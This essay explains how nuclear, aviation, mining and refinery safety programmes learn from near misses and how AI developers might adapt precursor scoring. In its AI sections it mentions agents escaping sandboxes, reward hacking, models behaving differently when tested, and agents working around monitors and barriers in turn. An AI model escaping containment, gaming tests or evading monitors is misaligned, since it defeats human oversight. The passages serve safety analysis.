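# How AI developers can learn safety rules from near misses before a first irrecoverable accident

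## What is a precursor, and why have safety rules usually come after deaths?

An accident precursor is an event or condition that contains part of the sequence leading to an accident. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies have collected and studied precursors for decades because their accidents are very damaging and happen too rarely to provide frequent lessons. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may be able to use the same method to develop safety rules before a first disaster.

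Two events at American nuclear plants show what a precursor is and how its lesson can go unused. On the evening of 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor near Toledo, Ohio, was half a year old and running at 9 per cent power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later described what happened in a precursor record, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. A control system designed to isolate a broken steam line gave a false signal, which closed a valve that should have stayed open. One steam generator, a vessel that carries heat away from the reactor, lost its water supply. With less heat leaving, the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let off steam. It opened and shut nine times, then stuck open. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, but coolant kept escaping, and within six minutes the remaining water was hot enough to boil at the pressure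 it was under.

The pressurizer, a tank that keeps the system's pressure steady, showed its maximum level, which wrongly suggested that the reactor had too much water. It was losing water through the valve at the top of that tank. In another account, the NRC said the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about twenty-one minutes. Around then, or a few minutes later (the two accounts differ), an operator realised that the relief valve was open and closed the block valve, a second valve in the same line. This stopped the leak, and the core remained intact.

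Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the crew of Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania faced almost the same sequence of events in a reactor from the same manufacturer. A feedwater pump failed, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck. This time the plant was running close to full power, and the leak went on for more than two hours. The operators took the full pressurizer to mean that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, did not think the Pennsylvania crew was careless. He argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that they followed their training.

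News of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse spread beyond the plant, but without most of its lesson. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the NRC and the reactors' manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had both disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for this kind of event, and it listed Davis-Besse first among them. That finding contradicts *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a National Academy of Engineering committee's review of precursor programmes in several industries, which reports that the plant's managers documented the event and learned from it but shared nothing outside the plant. The repairs at Davis-Besse suggest one reason most of the lesson did not spread. Staff installed a relay that had been missing from the relief valve's control circuit, monitored the control system for false signals and planned some new alarms.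 These measures all concerned equipment at one plant, and none would have told an operator elsewhere that the pressurizer can be full while the reactor is losing water.

### The basic terms

Engineers define most of these terms by the accident sequence, which runs from a first fault through increasingly dangerous events to the harm. An *accident* is an event that causes serious actual harm. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) defines a *precursor* as any accident sequence cut short, and a *near miss* as one cut short close to its end, with only a few ingredients of the accident missing. Other writers use *close call* or *near accident* to mean much the same thing.

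The National Academy of Engineering committee deliberately chose a broad definition of a precursor that includes standing conditions as well as events. Davis-Besse had both kinds. The relay was already missing before the event of 24 September, and its absence had done no harm. Gnoni and Saleh call this kind of dormant fault an accident pathogen. The missing relay was a precursor but not a near miss, because nothing had happened yet. The near miss was the event itself, from the false signal to the closing of the block valve.

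People at work do have trouble with this distinction. When a crane drops its load on empty ground, everyone can see a near miss. Gnoni and Saleh think workers who walk past a loose scaffold are less likely to report it because they think of a near miss as an event. In a study of chemical companies that Gnoni and Saleh cite, 68 per cent of respondents were confused about what counted as a near miss.

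A *hazardous state* is a condition in which only unfavourable circumstances are missing for an accident to follow. A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Hazardous States and Accidents*, which draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, puts the idea as a formula:

H ∧ E ⇔ A

An accident (A) happens if and only if the system is in a hazardous state (H) and conditions around it are bad (E). The post's example is an airliner that lands with less than thirty minutes of fuel. With so little left, a bit more bad luck would have meant a crash, although many people would say that the reserve did its job because the crew needed it and used it. Since the airline can't control luck, it has to control the fuel.

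Davis-Besse was in a hazardous state for as long as the valve stood open and nobody knew it. The low power helped the crew. Fuel in a new reactor at 9 per cent power gives off far less heat after a shutdown than fuel in a reactor that has been running near full power, so the operators had time to find the leak. Most real cases are less neat than the formula, though. The analyst chooses whether to count an operator's alertness as part of the system or as one of the conditions around it, and that choice changes the number of hazardous states recorded.

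A *barrier* is any technical or human safeguard that can stop a sequence of failures. Some barriers keep a sequence from starting, some halt it partway, and others limit the harm after an accident. Gnoni and Saleh advise analysts to ask whether a barrier or chance stopped each near miss. At Davis-Besse, the operator and the block valve halted the sequence, but it also helped that the reactor happened to be at low power. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not halt the sequence in time, which left the containment building around the reactor to limit the harm, and it held.

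Three Mile Island can itself be called a near miss because it did not release a large amount of radiation. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), an entry in a database of industrial incidents at the Institution of Chemical Engineers, calls it one and lists no deaths, no injuries and a cost of $973 million. Judged by the melted fuel and the financial loss, however, it was a grave accident. Neither label means much unless the harm is specified.

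The *escalation probability* is the chance that a given precursor would have developed into the accident, which nuclear engineers try to calculate. The *reporting threshold* is the level of severity or risk above which an event must be reported. Some organisations, including the NRC, build a severity threshold into their definition of a precursor. The National Academy of Engineering committee noted that if nobody has yet done a quantitative risk analysis of a young technology, it may be impossible to define precisely which precursors people should report.

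### Why accidents lead to rules more readily

Much the same fault lay behind the incidents at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, but the changes that followed differed in scale. Davis-Besse was followed by a relay, some monitoring and a plan for alarms. Three Mile Island was followed by sweeping changes in emergency planning, operator training, control-room design and radiation protection, along with stricter oversight by the NRC, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Deaths are not strictly necessary for new rules, since a ruined reactor was enough in 1979, when the releases of radiation were small and had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

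On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their instructions in a similar way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United alerted all its pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. The crash led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential national scheme to which pilots and air traffic controllers can report dangerous events.

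The new scheme did not always help. Its analysts noticed from pilots' reports that skilled crews had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even though they were keeping the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, this finding did not reach the Federal Aviation Administration officials who could have acted on it, and they took no corrective action until such turbulence had caused several accidents.

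In both aviation cases the warning did not arrive. At Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, people received the warning and disregarded it, which is harder to explain and harder to fix with a better reporting channel. One reason is that a near miss is weaker evidence of danger than an accident. The expected rate of accidents is the frequency of precursors multiplied by the probability that a precursor escalates. A near miss is a reason to think that precursors are more frequent than previously believed, but also that they escalate less often. The National Academy of Engineering committee calls such events inherently ambiguous for this reason. A manager who sees a stuck valve and an intact core can conclude in good faith that the safeguards work, which nobody can conclude after a meltdown.

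In *Warning, or False Alarm?*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman writes that "the odds are against" safety professionals who want to use a near miss to make people more careful. The professionals already know that the behaviour is dangerous, so the near miss reminds them of the danger. Someone who does not know how often the behaviour ends in a near miss and how often in an accident may just as reasonably interpret the near miss as a false alarm.

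Near misses also get less attention than accidents. A near miss has no dramatic ending, and the committee notes that decision makers find the remedies drawn from it less persuasive and easier to question. Their doubts have some basis, since accidents are partly random and no one can promise that a given remedy will prevent one. Legal worries push companies to analyse accidents thoroughly, but they also discourage some from putting precursors in writing, because the record may count against the company if an accident follows. These companies prefer to pass such news on by word of mouth.

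It is less clear whether investigators learn more about causes from an accident or a near miss. A near miss is in some ways better to investigate because the equipment is intact and the witnesses are alive, often with less reason to keep quiet. After an accident, the damage may be too great for a reliable reconstruction, and Tamuz points out that in a single accident it can be hard to tell a precursor from a coincidence. But accident investigators have the whole sequence of events, down to the harm. Investigators of a near miss must supply the last steps themselves, and anyone who dislikes the remedy can dispute those steps. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes organisations as balancing the need to agree on what happened against the need to get it right. An accident makes agreement much easier, and agreement probably does more than certainty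 about the cause to get a rule written.

These few cases do not establish how often rules have had to wait for harm. People also remember them because an accident followed. Investigators search for earlier warnings after a disaster and usually find some, but few people go back through the warnings that came to nothing. Rules do come from near misses as well. United's alert to its pilots was one, and American Airlines, in a joint programme with its pilots' association and the regulator, has used pilots' reports to rewrite confusing procedures. In both examples, the people who received the report could change the procedure themselves, whereas the analysts who spotted the trouble behind the 757s could only recommend changes.

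### The problem for AI

Commercial aviation now has few accidents, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2022) observes that learning only from rare events means learning rarely. AI developers could face a worse problem. An *irrecoverable accident* is one whose harm cannot be reversed and which removes the chance to correct the method and try again. People disagree about whether advanced AI could cause one. If the first major AI accident were of this kind, no commission would meet afterwards to write the rules, so developers would have to learn beforehand, from lesser events or from analysis. The National Academy of Engineering committee judged that near misses matter most to organisations that have not yet had a major accident, because each near miss shows part of what a major one would be like.

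Many of the lesser events involve an *AI agent*, an AI model that takes actions with tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers often run agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. They study a model's abilities and behavior through *evaluations*, which are tests that score how it handles set tasks. Sometimes a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*. An agent that gets out of its sandbox during an evaluation but damages nothing is comparable to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. A sandbox with a gap that no agent has yet found is more like the missing relay.

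## How do engineers measure how close an event came to disaster?

Nuclear engineers try to determine whether a near miss was a warning or a false alarm by calculating its escalation probability, which is the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for American plants since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

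The method grew out of a 1975 government study that listed the ways a reactor could reach core damage and estimated the likelihood of each. Engineers call this kind of study a probabilistic risk assessment. Reviewers were unsure that the list was complete (Coyne, 2024, *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*), and in 1978 they recommended analysing real events the same way. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident.

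### From an event report to a score

Federal rules require nuclear operators to report to the NRC every departure from the basis of their licence and every failure of a safety function. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), operators almost always comply because NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant and the penalties are severe.

One such report came from the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where a main transformer failed and caught fire on 21 March 2024. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the reactor shut down automatically. The fire had wrecked a second transformer, so some of the safety equipment lost its outside power and an emergency diesel generator took over. Too much water flowed into the steam generators until the operators cut it back by hand, and the excess water caused a drop in pressure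 that set off a signal for emergency injection.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory keep a report like this if the shutdown had complications, if the event was of a type that can start a core-damage sequence, or if a safety system failed. They also keep reports of any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. They screen out about 85 per cent of reports at this stage. They kept Waterford's because an emergency injection signal counts as a complication.

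An NRC analyst then takes over and can often rule an event out with a simple calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. The analyst also searches up to a year of the plant's other reports for equipment that was out of service at the same time, because two faults that each look harmless may be dangerous in combination.

For the events that remain, the analyst uses an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of feedwater, and splits in two at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works or fails. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence that ends in either a safe reactor or core damage. Each barrier also has its own *fault tree*, a diagram showing which combinations of broken parts, lost power and human error would make it fail.

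The analyst finds the real event on the tree and gives every barrier that failed that day a failure probability of 1. Barriers that worked keep their ordinary chance of failure, since they might not have worked. The computer then calculates the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. When an ice storm cut off outside power to the Point Beach plant in February 1971, both diesel generators started and carried the load, but the event still scored 2 × 10⁻³, or one in 500.

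Analysts first calculate the risk as if the crew repaired nothing, then allow for repairs and workarounds. To get credit from the NRC for a spare feedwater system, for example, a plant has to show that it had written procedures and trained operators before the event. A second analyst checks every result, and since 2024 each plant has had thirty days to comment on any event that the NRC proposes to call a precursor.

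### Two kinds of score

If something has actually started a sequence, the score is the *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP). It is the probability of core damage given the event that started the sequence and whatever else failed:

CCDP = P(core damage | initiating event and observed failures)

Suppose that a plant loses its main feedwater and two barriers remain. The numbers are illustrative. The emergency feedwater pumps fail 1 time in 100. The crew's last resort, pumping water into the reactor and letting it out through the relief valves, fails 5 times in 100. The core suffers damage only if both fail:

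0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The score is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If the emergency pumps had also failed, the analyst would replace their failure probability of 0.01 with 1, and the score would rise to 0.05, or one in 20.

Often nothing has started, and staff simply discover that a piece of safety equipment has not been working. For these degraded conditions the NRC calculates the *increase in core damage probability* (ΔCDP). It takes the rise in the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year, and multiplies it by the time the fault lasted. As an illustration, suppose that a broken generator raises the frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year for 96 days:

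(8 × 10⁻⁵ − 2 × 10⁻⁵) × 96/365 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵

The frequencies are invented, but the 96 days come from the 2024 failure of a diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. That failure gave each of the plant's two reactors a score between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The score depends heavily on how long a fault lasts, so the imaginary fault would have scored only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if staff had found it after one day. When a reactor shuts down while some of its equipment is already degraded, the analyst calculates both scores and keeps the higher one.

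A degraded condition counts as a precursor if it scores at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. An initiating event must score above 10⁻⁶ or a plant-specific threshold, whichever is higher. That threshold is the score the plant would get for permanently losing its feedwater or its condenser, which turns steam from the turbine back into water. This rule keeps uncomplicated shutdowns out of the count. The Waterford fire scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, below the plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the NRC did not call it a precursor. Four months later, a loss of outside power at South Texas Unit 1 did count, with a lower score of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Precursor totals for different plants are therefore not quite comparable.

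The NRC calls a precursor "important" from 10⁻⁴ and "significant" from 10⁻³, and it reports the significant ones to Congress.

### What the programme has found

The NRC's list of significant precursors, as of July 2024, contains 57 events. It omits Three Mile Island, where the core really did melt. Seven of the 57 happened at Davis-Besse, and only four of them date from after 1990. The scores cover a wide range:

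| Date | Plant | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled the emergency core cooling | 4 × 10⁻¹ |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instruments lost power, feedwater stopped and a steam generator dried out | 3 × 10⁻¹ |
| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | Feedwater stopped, and an operator's error cut off the emergency supply | 10⁻² |
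| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Inspectors found leaking nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A relief valve stuck open | 10⁻³ |

The 2002 finding at Davis-Besse is the latest on the list. Several weaknesses existed together, though nothing had yet started an accident sequence. If the damaged lid had given way, the plant would have needed to pump lost coolant back into the reactor. The analysts thought debris might have clogged the intake for that water and the pumps might have failed.

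The 1977 event closely resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident, yet it shares the lowest score on the list, one in a thousand, with nine other events. One later accident does not prove that score wrong, but a score accounts for a mistake like the Three Mile Island crew's misreading of the pressurizer only if an analyst has included it in the model.

The first study, published in 1982, covered about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists 138 for the ten years to 2018. There were 74 in the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total so far. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of the events and counted nine as precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection finding that had no associated report. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025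 Annual Report*, published on 16 June 2026, extended the series by another year.

The decline in the precursor rate since 1969 is statistically clear, but the rate shows no overall trend from 2015 to 2024. Failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common. They produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the highest three-year total on record. The NRC concludes that its oversight remains effective.

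It is hard to tell how much of the decline reflects safer plants. Reviewers in the 1970s and 1980s usually ignored a failure if a backup was still available, so the NRC now thinks they counted too few precursors, but the simplified calculations used before 1992 may have exaggerated some scores. Sattison thought the methods had changed too much for the annual reports to show overall risk trends. Counts also give little idea of total risk, because one serious event can add more risk than ten minor ones. Two of the 74 precursors in the latest decade, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the risk from all of them.

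### What the score depends on

A score covers only the routes to disaster on its event tree, and nobody can prove that a set of sequences is complete, however large the model. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), describes a risk assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland with 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. The same paper reports that the NRC's models failed to capture 30 per cent of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Coyne counts 67 models for operating American plants, and 23 of them include fires, although a fire produced the highest score on the list. For plants without a fire model, analysts have to judge the added risk from other studies.

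The analyst also needs a failure probability for each barrier. In the first study, analysts divided the number of times a system had failed by an estimate of how many times a test or real event had required it to work. Today the NRC uses industry-wide averages. Plants regularly test standby equipment such as diesel generators, so they gather failure data without having accidents. However, *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a safety system's chance of failure will generally differ between normal and accident conditions, so a barrier that passes its tests may be less reliable in an emergency.

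Multiplying 0.01 by 0.05 is correct only if the second figure still holds once the first barrier has failed. A shared cause is the easiest way to break that condition. In June 1973, all three auxiliary feedwater pumps at Turkey Point Unit 4 failed to start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits. If each pump had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million attempts, but that calculation is meaningless when the pumps share a circuit fault. In the feedwater example, suppose that whatever stops the emergency pumps also defeats the last resort half the time. The score rises to 0.01 × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻³, ten times higher than before. The NRC's models correct for common causes, but analysts can estimate these corrections well only for causes that have appeared in past failures.

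### Can scores be added into an accident rate?

The 1982 study also used precursors to estimate how often American reactors would suffer severe core damage, and arrived at 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or roughly once in 430 years of operating one reactor. The simplest way to make such an estimate is to add the scores:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of the scores ÷ reactor-years of operation

Adding up the probabilities of core damage from separate events gives an expected number of accidents. A hundred events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of core damage should produce one accident on average. Statisticians object that this simple sum is too high because it can count the same risk more than once.

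In the feedwater example, suppose that plants lose feedwater 1,000 times, which should lead to 0.5 accidents on average. The emergency pumps will fail in about 10 of those cases, which score 0.05 each and add up to 0.5. The other 990 score 5 × 10⁻⁴ each, because the method still assigns pumps that worked their ordinary chance of failure, and these add almost another 0.5. The total is about twice what it should be. The NRC's plant-specific threshold now excludes plain losses of feedwater, but the same double counting can occur with any initiating event that exceeds the threshold.

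Including accidents makes the problem worse. Wheatley and colleagues note that giving Three Mile Island a score of 1 treats the core melt as certain, although the relief valve could have closed. That one entry raises their estimate of core damage frequency over the whole history of American reactors from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

The sum can also be too low, because it omits events that analysts didn't score. In 1990 the NRC's analysts scored 28 precursors and set aside 53 other events as potentially significant but either impractical to analyse or too poorly documented. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared the sum with three other estimators on data from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true accident rate, so the study could compare the estimators only with one another, and its argument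 that the sum is biased upward is theoretical.

Some statisticians have responded by looking for a better formula. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several in simulations, where the true accident rate is known. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, developed a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior estimate of the rate and updates it with the precursor data.

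Wheatley and colleagues defend the sum as a rough guide because counting actual accidents gives such an imprecise estimate. Five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide give a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Precursors give about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for American reactors since 1980, with a range of 4 to 8 × 10⁻⁵. That narrow range assumes the scores are correct and leaves out any sequence that the models missed. The sum is precise enough to show the large fall in risk after Three Mile Island, which Wheatley and colleagues put at a factor of about a hundred, but probably not to distinguish one safe year from another.

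### Which inputs exist for AI agents?

Engineers have also used precursor statistics outside nuclear power. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013), for example, applies them to the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig accident. To score an AI agent's escape from its sandbox this way, an analyst would first have to choose which accident to measure its closeness to. Reactor analysts use core damage, a measurable state that most routes to a large radiation release pass through. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. An escaped agent might steal data, damage another company's computers or do something nobody has thought of, and each outcome would need its own event tree.

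Sattison argues that a precursor programme needs risk assessment mature enough for analysts to be confident they have identified the potential accident sequences. Risk assessment for AI does not meet that condition. A developer can draw a tree for a known route, such as an agent finding a gap in its sandbox, obtaining a password and reaching an outside system, but nobody can say what share of the dangerous routes such trees would cover.

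Data on individual barriers is easier to get. Developers can record every command an agent gives and, unlike reactor operators, can run the same agent through copies of the same situation thousands of times. If an automated monitor misses 3 of 300 dangerous actions, the developer has a first estimate of 0.01 for that barrier's probability of failure. Test runs could also help to score a gap that no agent has yet found, by giving some idea of how often agents would exploit it. Like the broken generator, the gap is a degraded condition, so its score also depends on how long it has existed.

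These estimates go out of date quickly because developers replace their models within months, while the NRC can average over decades of experience with similar pumps. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Test runs also provide little evidence about the human barriers, such as whether an engineer would notice an alert at night and stop the agent in time.

Independence between barriers is probably the hardest input to supply. If a developer uses a model to monitor a copy of itself, both may have the same blind spots. An agent trying to complete a task may also search for a way around each barrier in turn, so one that has got past the first is more likely than average to get past the next. Multiplying failure rates from separate tests would then make the event look safer than it was.

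The NRC's early models were also crude. They had two sets of generic event trees, one for each main type of American reactor, with four initiating events in each. AI developers could start even more simply, by ranking events by which barriers were left and whether one cause could defeat them all. But the NRC's analysts already had a full risk assessment to build on and a decade of reports that plants were required by law to file.

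## How well do precursors predict major accidents?

A nuclear analyst's score comes from a detailed model of one reactor. Most industries have no such model, so their managers count minor accidents and near misses instead, believing that a site with many of them is likely to have a major accident. That belief combines three claims: that minor and major events occur in a fixed ratio, that they have the same causes, and that reducing the minor events will reduce the major ones. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, large sites have more accidents of every kind than small ones, so the ratio could be steady even if minor and major accidents were related only through the number of people at work.

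### Heinrich's triangle

The idea of a fixed ratio goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, report that he analysed about 50,000 incidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. Safety professionals draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, thinks the triangle has attained "cult-like status" among them.

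Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers because his original data are no longer available. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) add in *Heinrich Revisited* that it is unclear whether the data came from a single workplace or a whole industry. Some later researchers have found a proportional relationship in their own data, but a British team that looked for one in health care found no fixed ratio.

The ratio also depends on what people count. Between 2000 and 2012, the American mines in Moore and Yorio's data recorded 772 deaths. For each death, they recorded about 2 permanently disabling injuries, 129 injuries that led to lost or restricted working days, 62 lesser injuries and 29 events without injury, so the counts don't form a triangle. The number of events without injury is low because mines have to report an event that hurt nobody only if it is on a short legal list, which includes roof falls,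 failures of hoisting equipment and fires that burn for more than thirty minutes. A longer list would have raised that number without making any mine more dangerous.

### A test on American mines

The same records allow a better test than looking for a ratio. Yorio and Moore asked whether a mine with more minor events in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. They studied 27,446 mines that had operated for at least two consecutive years. Nearly half were sand and gravel operations, about a quarter were stone quarries and mines, and a fifth were coal mines. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death during a year.

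The results are odds ratios, where 1.10 means that each additional event in one year is associated with 10 per cent higher odds of a death in the next. Yorio and Moore first tested each type of event alone, then tested all four together while adjusting for the number of hours worked at the mine.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, tested alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and other events |
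|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent predictive power came from mine size. Bigger mines have more injuries and more deaths, and once the model includes hours worked, the two most common kinds of injury no longer predict deaths. The second column may understate the predictive power, because hours worked affect the minor events as well as the deaths, so it is safest to read the two columns as upper and lower limits on it.

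Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect on the chance of a death as one disabling injury. They seem to have divided the percentages, but odds ratios combine by multiplication. Since 1.08 to the 25th power is about 6.8, the model implies about 25 near misses, and the second column implies about 16. A safety manager could not apply either figure elsewhere as a constant, and Yorio and Moore also reject a fixed ratio.

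The near misses predict deaths better when the comparison uses rates. Mines that went on to have a death had reported 1.21 events without injury per 100 full-time workers in the previous year, nearly seven times the rate of 0.18 at other mines. For lost-day injuries, the rates were 3.62 and 1.70, a difference of only about two times. The legal list selects events that could easily have killed someone, which may be why these events separate the mines better than injuries do, even though nobody was hurt in them.

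Another possible explanation is the type of mine, which the statistical model did not account for. About three quarters of these near misses were falls of rock from the roof or working face of a mine, and surface mines such as gravel pits have no roof. A high count may therefore partly indicate that a mine is underground, and underground mines could be more dangerous for other reasons.

The strongest results came from a different measure of severity, the number of working days lost to injuries. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 17 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that lost none. After allowing for hours worked, the odds were still 2.7 times as high. Mines that lost between 1 and 16 days had no higher odds of a death than mines that lost none. Yorio and Moore chose these boundaries after trying several groupings on the same data, so the pattern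 would probably be less clear in a new sample.

### Do minor injuries and deaths have the same causes?

Moore and colleagues broke down the mine records by cause. The table gives each cause's share of each kind of event, with a dash where the cause was not among the ten most common.

| Cause | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries | Lost-day injuries | Events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
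| Powered haulage (vehicles, conveyors) | 28.9% | 14.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 23.9% | 11.3% | – |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 3.0% | 24.7% | – |
| Dust explosion | 9.3% | – | – | 3.9% |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | – | 46.3% | 33.7% | – |

Lifting and carrying caused almost half of the disabling injuries and a third of the lost-day injuries, but it is not among the ten most common causes of death. Better lifting equipment could therefore almost halve a mine's disabling injuries while barely reducing its miners' risk of dying at work. Powered haulage killed the most miners but accounts for less than half a per cent of the near misses, because the legal list does not include a truck almost hitting someone. The near-miss records therefore contain hardly any information about the most common cause of death.

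Machinery does rank near the top for both deaths and injuries, so the causes overlap somewhat. The categories are broad, though, and two machinery accidents may have little in common. Studies that compared causes more closely disagree. Yorio and Moore cite a study of British railways that found consistent causes across minor and severe events, and a study of occupational accidents that found different causes. They also cite the safety consultant Fred Manuele, who argues that fatal accidents often happen without warning in the records of lesser events, so reducing minor injuries will not reduce deaths proportionally.

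### The Texas City explosion

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows what injury counts can miss. On 23 March, workers were restarting a unit after maintenance and filling a 170-foot distillation tower with flammable liquid. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), says the crew pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge could measure only a five-foot span near the bottom. Shortly after one o'clock, it showed about eight feet of liquid and a falling level, when the real level was 158 feet.

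The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid poured into a drum with an open vent stack, a design from the 1950s. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour. A truck with its engine running probably ignited the cloud. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead had been in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the drum.

The refinery had been getting safer by the measure BP watched most closely, its injury rate. In July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told his supervisors that their safety performance that year might be the best ever. Three workers had died there in 2004, but BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. Meanwhile, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

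On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP had some relevant figures but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Other companies also relied on injury rates, and the federal workplace safety regulator concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high.

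BP had worked hard on personal safety. Its rules dealt mainly with activities such as working at height, lifting loads and entering confined spaces, and they may well have prevented injuries. But falls from ladders, however frequent, are not precursors of an overfilled tower.

Other events at the refinery did resemble the start of the explosion. CSB investigators examined computer records of the unit's 19 startups since April 2000, including the one that ended in the explosion. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge. The operators allowed this because too little liquid could damage the furnace and they did not know how dangerous too much could be. In two earlier startups, the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened.

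There had also been warnings about the drum, which was involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Two led to fires, and in six a cloud of flammable vapour formed at or near ground level. The refinery's owners investigated at most three of them, according to the CSB's report, which gives conflicting counts. In the first of the eight, in February 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled while its gauge was stuck at 91 per cent.

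The comparison suggests that precursors must lie on the same causal path as the accident. This follows from Gnoni and Saleh's definition of a precursor as an accident sequence cut short, since an event can be part of a sequence only if further steps would complete it. A tower filled above its gauge could lead to the explosion after a few more hours of pumping, an open relief valve and a spark, but no further steps lead there from a worker's injured back. An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by tracking how often its models give rude or inaccurate answers and treating a fall in that figure as evidence that its agents will stay inside their sandboxes.

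Texas City is also evidence against the claim that reducing minor events will reduce major ones. Yorio and Moore expect fewer deaths at mines that reduce their lesser incidents, though by "an unknown proportion". Their study cannot confirm this because it compared mines with different records and did not test what happens when a mine reduces its incidents. A count can fall because managers have removed hazards that do not lead to major accidents, or because workers have stopped reporting. Texas City's 2005 safety plan listed as a risk that people were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

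### Counting close encounters

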